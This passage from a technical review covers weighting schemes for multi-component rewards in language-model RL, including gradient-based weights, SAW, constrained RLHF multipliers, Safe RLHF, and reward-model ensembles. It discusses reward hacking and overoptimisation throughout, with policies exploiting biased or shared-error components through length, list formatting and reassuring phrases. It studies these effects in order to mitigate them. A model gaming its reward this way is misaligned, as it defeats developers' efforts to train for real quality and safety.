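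Lu and colleagues derive the rule by asking which weights would most increase the unweighted sum of all the components after the next update. This is reasonable if the sum represents what the designers want. If several components share a bias, the sum has it too, and the rule shifts weight towards those components.

An example with gradients in just two directions, quality and length, makes this concrete. Suppose extra length has no value in itself.

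| Component | Gradient (quality, length) | Influence | Starting weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sound | (1, 0.2) | 1.98 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Biased | (0.3, 1) | 2.85 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| More biased | (0.2, 1.2) | 3.18 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The three gradients add up to (1.5, 2.4), so the influence of the mostly sound component is 1 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 1.98. With η/μ = 0.5, the rule multiplies its weight by e^0.99 ≈ 2.69 and that of the most biased component by e^1.59 ≈ 4.90. The last column gives the weights after rescaling. With equal weights, the update pushed length 1.6 times as hard as quality. The new weights raise this ratio to 2.15, and a second step with the same gradients would raise it to 2.76 (own calculation).

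The same rule reinforces a strong bias that most components share, but it can suppress a weak one that the other components lack. Suppose instead that two mostly sound components have gradients of (1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.1), and that a third rewards only length, with a gradient of (0, 0.5). The rule lowers the third weight from 0.33 to 0.19, and the ratio of length to quality in the update falls from 0.42 to 0.28 (own calculation).

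It also tends to give noise too much weight. The gradient of a purely random component is zero on average, but an estimate from a limited batch of responses is not zero, and its squared length adds to the component's influence. Influence also depends on scale, since doubling a component's scores doubles its gradient and quadruples the squared part of its influence (own derivation).

Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the learning rates shrink quickly enough for their sum to converge. In theory, this keeps any weight from approaching zero or one, but the bound can be very loose. With three components, gradient norms of at most 1 and values of η/μ that sum to 1, it allows one weight to grow to about 400 times another when both start equal (own calculation).

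In practice, they used a decaying learning rate and, to save time, calculated gradients only from the model's middle layers. They also switched off clipping, a common limit on the size of each update, because it conflicts with the derivation.

The gradient-based rule also brought gains for Qwen3-8B with algorithms other than GRPO. With REINFORCE, an older algorithm, it reached an average accuracy of 0.802, compared with 0.755 to 0.764 for the three fixed weightings. Its answers were also shorter, at 1,202 tokens instead of 1,336 to 1,375, and scored slightly higher for clarity. With RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, the rule produced the shortest and clearest answers, but its accuracy of 0.820 was lower than the best fixed weighting's 0.830.

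In runs that trained one component at a time, conciseness stopped improving at about step 165 and clarity only after step 240, which confirms that they are learned at different speeds. Moving weight away from a component the model has already learned is a sensible use of limited training, but it works less well if learning one component undoes another. Lu and colleagues suspect that the two models with limited gains, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, either had little room for improvement after pretraining or lacked the capacity to learn every component.

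### Weights from relative spread

The gradient-based rule is expensive because it needs an extra pass through the model for each component. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, propose a much cheaper rule for the same purpose. It uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a component's scores divided by their mean:

CVᵢ = σᵢ / μᵢ

wᵢ = CVᵢ / Σₖ CVₖ

Here μᵢ is the component's average score over the whole batch. A component on which nearly all responses score highly has a low coefficient and receives little weight. The idea is that the model has already learned that component, so the remaining differences are mostly noise.

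Their main illustration uses four responses and two components. My reconstruction below reproduces the advantages they report. The first component is almost at its maximum, and its scores differ from their mean by −0.03, +0.03, 0 and 0, which is only noise. The model is just starting to learn the second component, on which the first response scores 0.04 and the rest score 0. Training should therefore reinforce the first response. But its lead of 0.03 over the average on the second component cancels against the noise in the first, so GRPO gives it an advantage of 0 and gives the second response 1.63. Weighting by the coefficient of variation puts about 99% of the weight on the second component and raises the first response's advantage to 1.73.

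Normalising each component separately doesn't solve this. In a similar example for GDPO, noise of ±0.05 on a nearly perfect component becomes ±1.41 after normalisation, close to the 1.73 that the better response gets on the other component. With negative noise, the better response totals 0.32, while a worse response with positive noise totals 0.84 (own calculation).

Both examples assume that noise is small relative to the component's mean, and the result is very different when a component is noisy throughout. Suppose one component scores responses at random, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while a sound one has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their coefficients of variation are 1 and 0.125, so the random component gets 89% of the weight.

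The next table shows how the effect on training depends on the algorithm, assuming that the components are independent and vary as much within each group as across the batch (own calculation).

| Weighting rule | Correlation of advantage with sound component | Correlation with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, GRPO | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Equal weights, GDPO or MO-GRPO | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| SAW with GRPO | 0.04 | 1.00 |
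| SAW with GDPO | 0.12 | 0.99 |

SAW makes the problem worse with either algorithm. The noise obscures the signal from the unflawed component, so learning nearly stops. The policy doesn't learn anything harmful from the noise, because no kind of response is consistently rewarded by it.

If a share p of responses pass a pass-or-fail component, its coefficient of variation is √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 when 10% pass and 0.33 when 90% do (own derivation). The weight therefore depends only on the pass rate, so a difficult test that 10% of responses deserve to pass gets the same weight as a broken one that passes 10% at random.

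The coefficient also depends on the zero point of the scale, even though adding a constant to every score is harmless in training. If the random component's mean were 1.3 instead of 0.3, its share of the weight would fall from 89% to 65% (own calculation). He et al. acknowledge this dependence, and where scores can be negative, they first subtract the lowest possible value. They know this value for their own components, but a learned reward model may not have one. They have tried the method with only two components.

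Their tool-calling experiments used the same kind of format and correctness scores as Liu and colleagues did. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, when format had barely begun to improve. Format then rose sooner under SAW than under GRPO or the gradient-based rule. The table gives the models' overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark with its own test cases.

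| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.25% | 34.57% |
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% |
| GRPO with gradient-based weights | 33.41% | 35.60% |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% |
| GDPO with gradient-based weights | 33.93% | 36.43% |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% |

SAW came out ahead each time, but only by 0.08 to 1.04 points over equal weights. The benchmark has 3,331 cases, so a score near 34% has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points (own calculation), although comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise because they were tested on the same cases. The averages cover four evaluation runs and do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

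The saving in training time is much clearer. For the larger model, a training step took 119 seconds with GRPO, 122 with SAW and 344 with gradient-based weighting. Across all settings, SAW added less than 3% to GRPO's time per step, while gradient-based weighting added 159% to 189%.

*JudgePanel* (2026) uses another rule that takes little compute. It sets a target for each component and raises the component's weight according to how far the batch average falls below that target. The paper reports that these adaptive weights did better than fixed ones. This rule can also fail when a component is random. If the component's average stays at 0.3 whatever the policy does and its target is 0.9, the shortfall stays at 0.6 and keeps its weight raised, while a sound component loses weight as the model learns it (own derivation).

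### What the experiments can detect

An experiment can show the harm done by a flawed component only if it includes such a component and the results are evaluated with a measure other than that component. Most of the experiments above lack either the flawed component or the separate measure.

Lu and colleagues scored all three components of their mathematics reward with fixed rules. The accuracy rule required an exact match with the known answer, which leaves little to exploit. The conciseness rule compared the length of a response with the average of earlier ones. The clarity rule checked for words that mark explicit steps, such as "first" and "second". A response could pass this check by adding such words without becoming clearer, and the evaluation measured clarity the same way. The reported rise in clarity therefore shows that the method improved the score, but not that people would find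 the reasoning easier to follow.

He and colleagues also tested SAW on summaries of Reddit posts. A Gemini model scored each summary out of 10 for quality and out of 10 for conciseness, in both training and evaluation. SAW raised the total from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. If the judge favors some irrelevant feature, a method that exploits it more efficiently would also get a higher total. The tool-calling test doesn't have this weakness because its benchmark is separate from the reward, but its gains are less certain.

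The results of such comparisons also depend on which fixed weights are used. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) tested four settings of a single ratio between fixed weights on video question answering. Accuracy ranged from 37.8 to 42.9 and average length from 468 to 1,180 tokens. The paper notes that beating one fixed setting does not show that a method beats fixed weights in general. He and colleagues compared SAW only with equal weights, and in their tool-calling reward the correctness score spans six points while the format score spans one. Part of SAW's advantage over GRPO may come from correcting that mismatch, which a larger fixed weight on format could also have done.

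No published experiment appears to have deliberately corrupted one of several reward components, trained a language model on them, and compared static with dynamic weights. The bandit test of MO-GRPO comes fairly close because it gives each component a known amount of noise, but it involves neither a language model nor a bias. The translation runs use a language model and a biased component, but the researchers did not choose the bias or vary its strength.

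There is more work on corrupting a single reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyses a pass-or-fail reward that wrongly passes a share ρ⁺ of bad responses and wrongly fails a share ρ⁻ of good ones. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, these errors multiply the gradient by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, so error rates of 10% and 20% shrink it to 70% of its error-free size. Correcting for estimated error rates raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding.

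Normalising several components hides this loss of signal. Suppose half of all responses are correct and a checker misjudges 20% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. Its verdicts have the same spread as a perfect checker's, so MO-GRPO and SAW would give both checkers the same weight, even though the flawed checker's verdicts have a correlation of only 0.6 with correctness (own calculation).

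*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the criteria of a rubric as reward components. It corrupts a judge's verdicts on a fixed 30% of the criteria and leaves the rest intact. The method uses item response theory, which in educational testing estimates how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. The method has access only to the corrupted verdicts.

The experiment measures how closely the resulting advantages match those from clean verdicts, where 100% means they point in the same direction. At a corruption level of 0.20, the method scored 3.0 to 7.0 points higher, depending on the dataset, than the criterion score, a reward computed from the same corrupted verdicts. The experiment compares training signals rather than trained models, but it suggests that a rule that sees only the scores can reduce the effect of some errors.

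Rubric criteria overlap, so if most of them favour the same responses, a criterion with random verdicts stands out by disagreeing. Disagreement would be a misleading test for components that measure different things, because a sound brevity score may have no correlation with correctness or safety, just like a random one. And if several criteria share a bias, they agree with one another, so a rule that rewards agreement would give them more weight.

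## Do weights tied to an outside measure of quality do better?

Detecting when higher component scores stop improving quality requires an outside measure, meaning evidence of quality that doesn't come from the components being weighted. One way to use such a measure is to find how far each component's score can usefully rise, then train the policy to that level and no further. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which they believe is the first study of overoptimisation in combined rewards. In most of their experiments, the outside measure is used to set the target levels, but the weights still respond only to the components' scores during training.

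### Finding the proxy points

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. Given a snippet of conversation, the model wrote the next utterance. Two components compared this utterance with what the human speaker had said. METEOR measures the overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both utterances the same intent, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

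Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of six other metrics, rather than human ratings, as the outside measure. Three also measure overlap with the human utterance, and the other three measure the diversity of the model's text. They chose these metrics so that the average would eventually fall as METEOR or intent rose, and they say that the average does not model human preferences. The study therefore tests a remedy for overoptimisation, but it cannot show how common overoptimisation is.

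They first trained on one component at a time, with five runs for each and no KL penalty, and checked the outside measure of quality at intervals. The outside measure rose and then fell as the component's score increased. The peak is called that component's proxy point.

Training on one component also changes the other, so the researchers plotted the outside measure against both scores together. They fitted a smooth surface to the points, ignored regions with little data, and took the highest point on the surface. This joint proxy point differed from the points found for each score separately. It is a prediction from the surface, and no single run had reached it. The thresholds in the main experiments were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

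Correlation between components moves the proxy points. Suppose, for example, that quality is 10 − (u − 4)² − (v − 2)², where u and v are the average scores on two components. Quality is highest at u = 4 and v = 2. If training on u leaves v at zero, and vice versa, quality peaks at these values in the separate runs. But if the two scores always rise together and stay equal, quality peaks at a score of 3 in both runs. Using 3 as the threshold for each component gives a quality of 8 instead of 10 (own calculation).

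### How the multipliers act as weights

With the thresholds θᵢ in hand, the training problem becomes

maximise −KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to Jᵢ ≥ θᵢ for every component i

where Jᵢ is the policy's average score on component i. The policy should stay as close to the starting model as it can while every component reaches its threshold. The standard technique for such problems folds the constraints into one expression, the Lagrangian:

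L(π, μ) = −KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σᵢ μᵢ (Jᵢ − θᵢ)

Training updates the policy to raise L and the multipliers μᵢ to lower it. The thresholds only add a constant to the policy's objective, so the policy is in effect trained on a sum of the components weighted by the multipliers. Each multiplier rises while its component is below the threshold and falls while the component is above it.

The raw multipliers were unstable in practice, so Moskovitz and colleagues passed them through a function f that limits their size. The update is then

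μᵢ ← μᵢ + η (θᵢ − Jᵢ) f′(μᵢ)

and f(μᵢ) is the weight. They tested two main versions, both built on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm that limits the size of each policy update. μ-PPO requires each component to score *at least* its threshold and uses the sigmoid function σ, which keeps the weights between 0 and 1. ξ-PPO requires each component to score *exactly* its threshold and uses tanh, which allows weights from −1 to 1.

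Suppose the multiplier for intent is 0, the threshold is 0.48, the policy scores 0.44 and the learning rate is an illustrative 10. The slope of σ at zero is 0.25, so the multiplier in μ-PPO rises by 10 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.1. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so the multiplier in ξ-PPO rises by 0.4. The table shows the resulting weights and the weights for a score of 0.52 (own calculation).

| | Weight in μ-PPO | Weight in ξ-PPO |
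|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.50 | 0 |
| After a score of 0.44 | 0.525 | 0.38 |
| After a score of 0.52 | 0.475 | −0.38 |

When the score is too high, μ-PPO only pushes it up a little less, while ξ-PPO starts to push it back down. In the experiments, μ-PPO did drift above the intent threshold.

Training towards exact targets can also produce the negative weight that cancelled the length bias in the earlier example, where r₁ = q + 0.6ℓ and r₂ = q + 0.2ℓ. Suppose that quality q and length ℓ are independent and normal under the starting model, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raising average quality to 1 without changing average length would make both components average 1. If training must hit these two values exactly, the multipliers settle at the earlier weights, −0.5 and 1.5. If the components only have to average at least 1, the multipliers settle at 0 and 0.96, and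 responses end up 0.19 standard deviations longer on average (own derivation). Exact targets don't require anyone to know how strongly each component favours length, because the two targets contain that information.

But the procedure above might not find those targets. In this example, training on either component alone leaves the average of r₁ between 8% and 21% above that of r₂, so the point where both averages equal 1 lies outside the region that the runs explore (own derivation).

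### Results on dialogue

The main comparison was ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The researchers gave it the best weights from ten trial runs, as many runs as they had used to find the proxy points. Both methods therefore used the outside measure, but the search for proxy points took 20 measurements per run by default, while picking the best weights requires only one per run.

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO scored highest on the outside measure, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end. A third constrained version, All-PPO, maximised the weighted sum while keeping each component *below* its threshold. It did less well, probably because it had to maximise scores that its own constraints held down, which made the weights oscillate.

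Another method, PPO-SAT, used the same targets with fixed weights, so comparing it with μ-PPO and ξ-PPO might have shown whether the weights need to change. It also did worse than both, but this may be because it penalises the squared distance between a score and its target, rather than because its weights are fixed. An intent score can only be 0 or 1, and its target is 0.48. If the penalty applies to each utterance, as the formula suggests, it is (1 − 0.48)² ≈ 0.27 for a matching intent and 0.48² ≈ 0.23 for a mismatch, so PPO-SAT would slightly favour the wrong intent (own calculation).

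How well fixed weights work also depends on when training stops. In runs three times as long as the settings were designed for, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO. But there were only three runs per method, and one ξ-PPO run broke down after about twice the normal length. Its METEOR score fell below the threshold, and the outside measure fell with it.

ξ-PPO ended with a lower score when both thresholds were moved 10% in either direction. With lower thresholds, it improved faster at first but then levelled off. With higher thresholds, it raised the component scores past the point where increases were useful. Proxy points chosen jointly worked better than ones chosen separately.

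Since finding the thresholds took ten runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also tried searching for them during a single run. They used the Nelder-Mead method, which keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds. It trains the policy to reach each pair in turn, scores it there on the outside measure, and then replaces the worst pair, usually with one on the opposite side of the other two. This run still reached a strong score and took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one (own calculation). In this version, the outside measure influences the weights throughout training.

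Some runs of the search stopped at a local peak. The researchers warn that few pairs of thresholds were achievable, so the search may have started close to a good one. When BLEU, which measures word overlap, was added as a third component, the search beat PPO using a third of the training steps. But BLEU is also one of the six metrics in the outside measure, so that test is less independent.

They say the main limitation is that every version needs some access to true quality, and they suggest pausing training occasionally to have human raters or another AI system judge it. They also call for tests on more kinds of task and with more components. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the constrained method to a learned reward model, using a gold model as the outside measure.

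A higher score on the outside measure is also weak evidence of a better conversation. In one published example, a patient has described a sore throat and a headache, and the doctor has just announced an examination. The ξ-PPO model continues with "What is your condition? Do you have any fever? No". This scored 0.70, the highest of the six methods shown, although it is the wrong speaker's line and answers its own question.

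### A threshold on a biased score

Adding the same amount to every score is harmless in a weighted sum, but not when the scores are held to a threshold. If a component scores every response 0.05 too high, it meets a threshold of 0.48 when its real value is only 0.43. The multiplier then stops rising because the constraint appears to hold (own calculation).

This is close to the test with lower thresholds, since 10% below 0.48 is 0.432. That test also lowered the METEOR threshold, so it doesn't isolate the effect of this error, but it suggests that an error of this size can matter.

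The harm from a constant error in the component's reported scores depends largely on how developers choose the threshold. If they choose it by comparing those scores with an outside measure, the error cancels out, because they would observe that quality peaks at a reported 0.53 and use that as the threshold. The error causes harm when they choose the threshold in advance, for example because zero is supposed to mean "safe", or when the error grows after they have chosen the threshold.

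Training can easily make an error grow. Suppose the component adds 0.05 only to responses that include a reassuring phrase, and hardly any did when the developers set the threshold. As the policy learns to include the phrase in every response, the reported score can stay at 0.48 while the real value falls to 0.43. The multiplier doesn't respond because the reported score hasn't changed (own derivation).

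Results about multipliers have the same limitation. Suppose a multiplier λ changes by α times the amount by which a cost exceeds its limit, and can't fall below zero. After K updates, the average excess is at most

(λ_K − λ₀) / (αK)

because a larger excess would have pushed λ higher. If α = 0.1 and λ rises from 1 to 3 over 1,000 updates, the average cost can exceed its limit by at most 0.02 (own calculation). *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), which is not about language models, proves a bound of this kind for a multiplier driven by measured costs rather than a learned estimate. The bound always concerns whichever cost drives the multiplier. If a learned model supplies that cost, the real cost can be higher.

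The same paper shows that the feedback works as intended where the learned cost estimate is accurate. This suggests that measuring the real cost may not be enough. The multiplier sets how hard to push costs down, but the policy still needs accurate scores to learn which changes lower them.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) places its constraint on harm. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model assigns a positive cost to responses it classifies as harmful. The safety labels are needed to set the zero point, because rankings only provide information about differences between costs.

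The policy then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold. The multiplier follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (average cost − threshold)

In the second and third rounds of training, α was 0.04 and the threshold was −3. If λ is 1 and the average cost is −2, the cost exceeds the threshold by 1 and λ rises to about 1.04 (own calculation). The average cost is a moving average of the cost model's own output. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for models that also process images.

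A threshold of −3 leaves some room for error, because even if the cost model rated every response 3 points too safe, the true average cost would be no higher than zero. But the average can meet the threshold even when some responses are harmful. If 90% of responses have a cost of −4 and 10% have a cost of +6, the average is exactly −3 (own calculation). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that go beyond the average. HC-RLHF replaces the constraint with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs. Neither method makes the cost model more accurate.

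Dai and colleagues' cost model made errors, and the multiplier is set without any information about them. The model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the second and third. Given two responses, it identified the more harmful one about 75% of the time.

Even so, three rounds of training cut the share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. But each round included fresh human labels and newly trained reward and cost models, and the last two also added prompts from researchers who had tried to provoke harmful answers. The improvement therefore comes from the whole process, not just the changing multiplier.

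A separate experiment compared the changing multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low or very high weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF. This favours dynamic weighting, though GPT-4, rather than people, judged the results. Safe RLHF also divides its training signal by 1 + λ. If the fixed-weight runs lacked this step, as their formula suggests, a larger weight would also have made the KL penalty relatively weaker.

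Harmlessness improved far less when the output of a plain safety classifier replaced the cost model, so the quality of the component also mattered a good deal.

### What the convergence proofs cover

Multipliers can oscillate instead of settling. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) explain in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard methods guarantee only that the average of the models over the whole run approaches the best solution. This guarantee is of limited use because developers deploy the final model.

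The paper illustrates the problem with a policy that chooses between two actions. The first action has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The average safety score must be at least zero, so the policy may choose the first action at most 30% of the time. The best policy chooses it exactly 30% of the time, which the starting policy already does.

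With a multiplier λ on safety, the first action's combined reward exceeds the second's by 1 − λ. At λ = 1 the two actions have equal combined reward, and the policy stays where it started. But the KL penalty is weak (β = 0.05), so small errors in λ change the policy a lot. The optimal policy takes the first action 76% of the time at λ = 0.9 and only 5% of the time at λ = 1.1 (own calculation). The multiplier keeps changing until the policy has responded, and by then it has overshot. In the paper's simulation, standard updates never settle.

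Li and colleagues' remedy is to anticipate the next step. In their language model experiments, the multiplier responds to 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, where gₜ is the current gap between the safety score and its threshold. If a shortfall shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, the multiplier responds as if it were 0.02 and slows down early (own calculation). They prove that the final policy then converges to the best solution if it can represent any distribution over responses, and to a region around that solution if the policy is a neural network.

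The guarantee applies to learned rewards, not true ones, because both the objective and the constraints in the theorem use reward models fitted to human choices in the usual way. The remaining error in the neural network result accounts for sampling noise and approximation in the policy updates, but not for errors in the reward models. If a safety model is biased, the method still converges to a policy that satisfies the biased constraint.

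The experiments also lack an outside measure of harm. They use the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF for training, and they score the final policies with proxy models too. The new method scored better than the standard one on both reward and safety, at step sizes deliberately large enough to make the standard method unstable. This is evidence of greater stability.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) bounds how far the trained policy can fall short on the true reward and the true cost. These are the functions that generated the human comparisons, which the proof assumes follow the Bradley-Terry model. The bounds also depend on how well the data cover the possible responses, unless the method can collect new comparisons during training. They account for random labelling errors, but any mistake that labellers make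 consistently is part of the "true" cost.

In theory, the constrained problem can be solved without changing the weights during training. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that with a KL penalty, one can calculate the best multiplier from the starting model's responses, then train once with that weight fixed. In the two-action example, this means setting λ to 1. The paper's constraint requires the new model to be safer than the starting model by a set margin, rather than to reach an absolute score. A safety model that overrates every response by the same amount therefore does no harm, because the error cancels in the comparison, though an error that grows during training does not.

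The calculation assumes that training reaches the ideal policy for the chosen weight. Li and colleagues point out that a large neural network may not reach that policy. Adjusting the multiplier during training has the advantage that it can respond to the actual policy and correct for this.

### Separating the two effects

The clearest evidence that an outside measure helps comes from tests in which Moskovitz and colleagues changed only the thresholds in ξ-PPO. Worse thresholds gave worse results, even though the weights could adjust during every run. Dynamic weights can steer the components to a target, but they provide no check on whether the target is good.

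The evidence for changing the weights during training is less direct. Ordinary PPO also used the outside measure to choose its weights, so having that measure does not by itself explain why ξ-PPO did better. But ξ-PPO aims for a target while PPO keeps pushing the scores up, and this difference alone could explain the gap. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that adjusting the weights and the policy together helps in itself, because even the best weights may fail if they are fixed from the start. This can happen when several policies tie for the highest weighted score. In the tabular setting, however, the KL term breaks such ties, so the right fixed weights would lead to the same policy as adjusting them (own derivation).

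As with schedules in general, changing the weights during training can avoid a search for the right fixed weights. Here it can also keep the components near their targets if training runs longer than planned. Neither Moskovitz and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues report a run with the weights fixed at the multipliers' averages, which would show whether changing the weights has any benefit beyond these two.

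## Does it help to set the weights separately for each response?

Constrained training adjusts its multipliers based on average scores, so at any one step every response gets the same weights. But a reward model may score only a few responses incorrectly, and lowering its weight everywhere also reduces the influence of its correct scores. Setting the weights separately for each response avoids this problem, provided that there is a way to tell which scores are unreliable. This information usually comes from an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same attribute. If their scores for a response differ widely, at least one of them must be wrong.

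### Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement

The simplest rule uses only the lowest score in the ensemble. For each response, it puts a weight of 1 on the most pessimistic model and 0 on the others. A second rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

R = mean(rᵢ) − λ · var(rᵢ)

Suppose three models score three responses, and all three overrate response C because of a shared error. The table shows the result of applying each rule to their scores (own calculation).

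| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |
| B | 6.0, 2.0, 2.2 | 3.40 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| C | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Between A and B, the mean picks B because of a single score of 6.0, while the other two rules pick A. When C is available, all three rules pick C. C's scores are as close together as A's, so the other two rules don't mark it down.

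The variance penalty also amounts to a set of weights. In an ensemble of k models, a small rise in rᵢ changes R by that rise times a weight of (1/k)(1 − 2λ(rᵢ − mean)). For response B, the three weights are −0.53, 0.80 and 0.73. The optimistic model gets a negative weight, so raising its score further lowers the reward. The penalty can be too strong, since a response that scores 2.0 with all three models gets a reward of 2.0 and beats B, although no model scores it higher than it scores B (own derivation).

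A softer version of the minimum avoids this problem. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single reward with a probability distribution over possible rewards. One of its two justifications assumes the worst distribution, subject to a KL penalty for departing from the original one. For an ensemble with equal starting weights, this gives (own derivation)

R = −(1/τ) log((1/k) Σᵢ exp(−τ rᵢ))

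and the weight on model i is proportional to exp(−τ rᵢ). As τ grows, R approaches the minimum, and as τ shrinks, it approaches the mean. When the scores are close together, it nearly equals the variance penalty with λ = τ/2. At τ = 1, response B gets 2.49 and its weights are 0.01, 0.54 and 0.45. No weight is ever negative, so a higher score never lowers the reward.

### How well ensembles work

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in a close copy of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 46,000 prompts. An ensemble normally had five proxies that shared the same data and pretrained model and differed only in the random seed, which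 set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The researchers also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They then optimised a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, using either best-of-n with n up to 12,500 or 3,000 steps of PPO.

With best-of-n, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single proxy with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

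The decline was harder to stop with PPO, where neither pessimistic rule was enough by itself. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced the gains substantially. With noisy labels, the variance between the five proxies grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty. This fits the explanation that a policy trained on the mean exploits whichever proxy scores a response too highly.

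However, the design suits ensembles. The gold model supplied the labels and the flips were random, so the five proxies didn't learn any consistent bias from the labels.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained copy with ensembles whose members came from different ones.

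Reward models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data but differed a great deal in which of a policy's responses they chose. Given 16 summaries, two of the largest reward models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model, but only 40% of the time if they didn't. The next table gives the share of prompts on which the response selected by the largest reward models beat one from the starting model.

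| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Separate pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Separate pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Most of the benefit came from averaging more varied models. Setting the weights separately for each response added nothing here, and plain averaging was usually the best method or close to it. The pessimistic rules did slightly better for summaries with the smaller reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem in that setting, which would fit Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels.

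The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share the ensemble's errors. Scores from a second judge, a general language model that had not seen those data, showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning. Ensembles did not always prevent overoptimisation, even by the first judge's scores. With the smallest reward models, cutting an already weak KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the average summary score from −0.34 to −0.82 for an ensemble of separately pretrained models, and from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single model.

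### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that an ensemble did not prevent in policies' outputs. In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the source. Summaries from policies trained for factual accuracy instead became shorter and left out numbers.

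The researchers tracked these habits with the mean of a separately pretrained ensemble and with each of its members. Only three of the five members produced a share of lists near 50%, so using the minimum across members might have restrained that habit somewhat, but it could not do much about a habit that every member rewards. Their explanation is that an ensemble indicates uncertainty well for borderline cases but poorly for responses far from the training data, where all its members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

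The earlier length example shows when pessimism can help. With r₁ = q + 0.6ℓ and r₂ = q + 0.2ℓ, the minimum is r₂ for every response longer than average, so extra length still raises the reward. If we add r₃ = q − 0.4ℓ, the minimum is r₃ for long responses and r₁ for short ones, so any departure from average length lowers the reward (own derivation). This stops the drift towards long answers and doesn't require knowing the coefficients. But it introduces a bias towards average length, which the right fixed weights would avoid.

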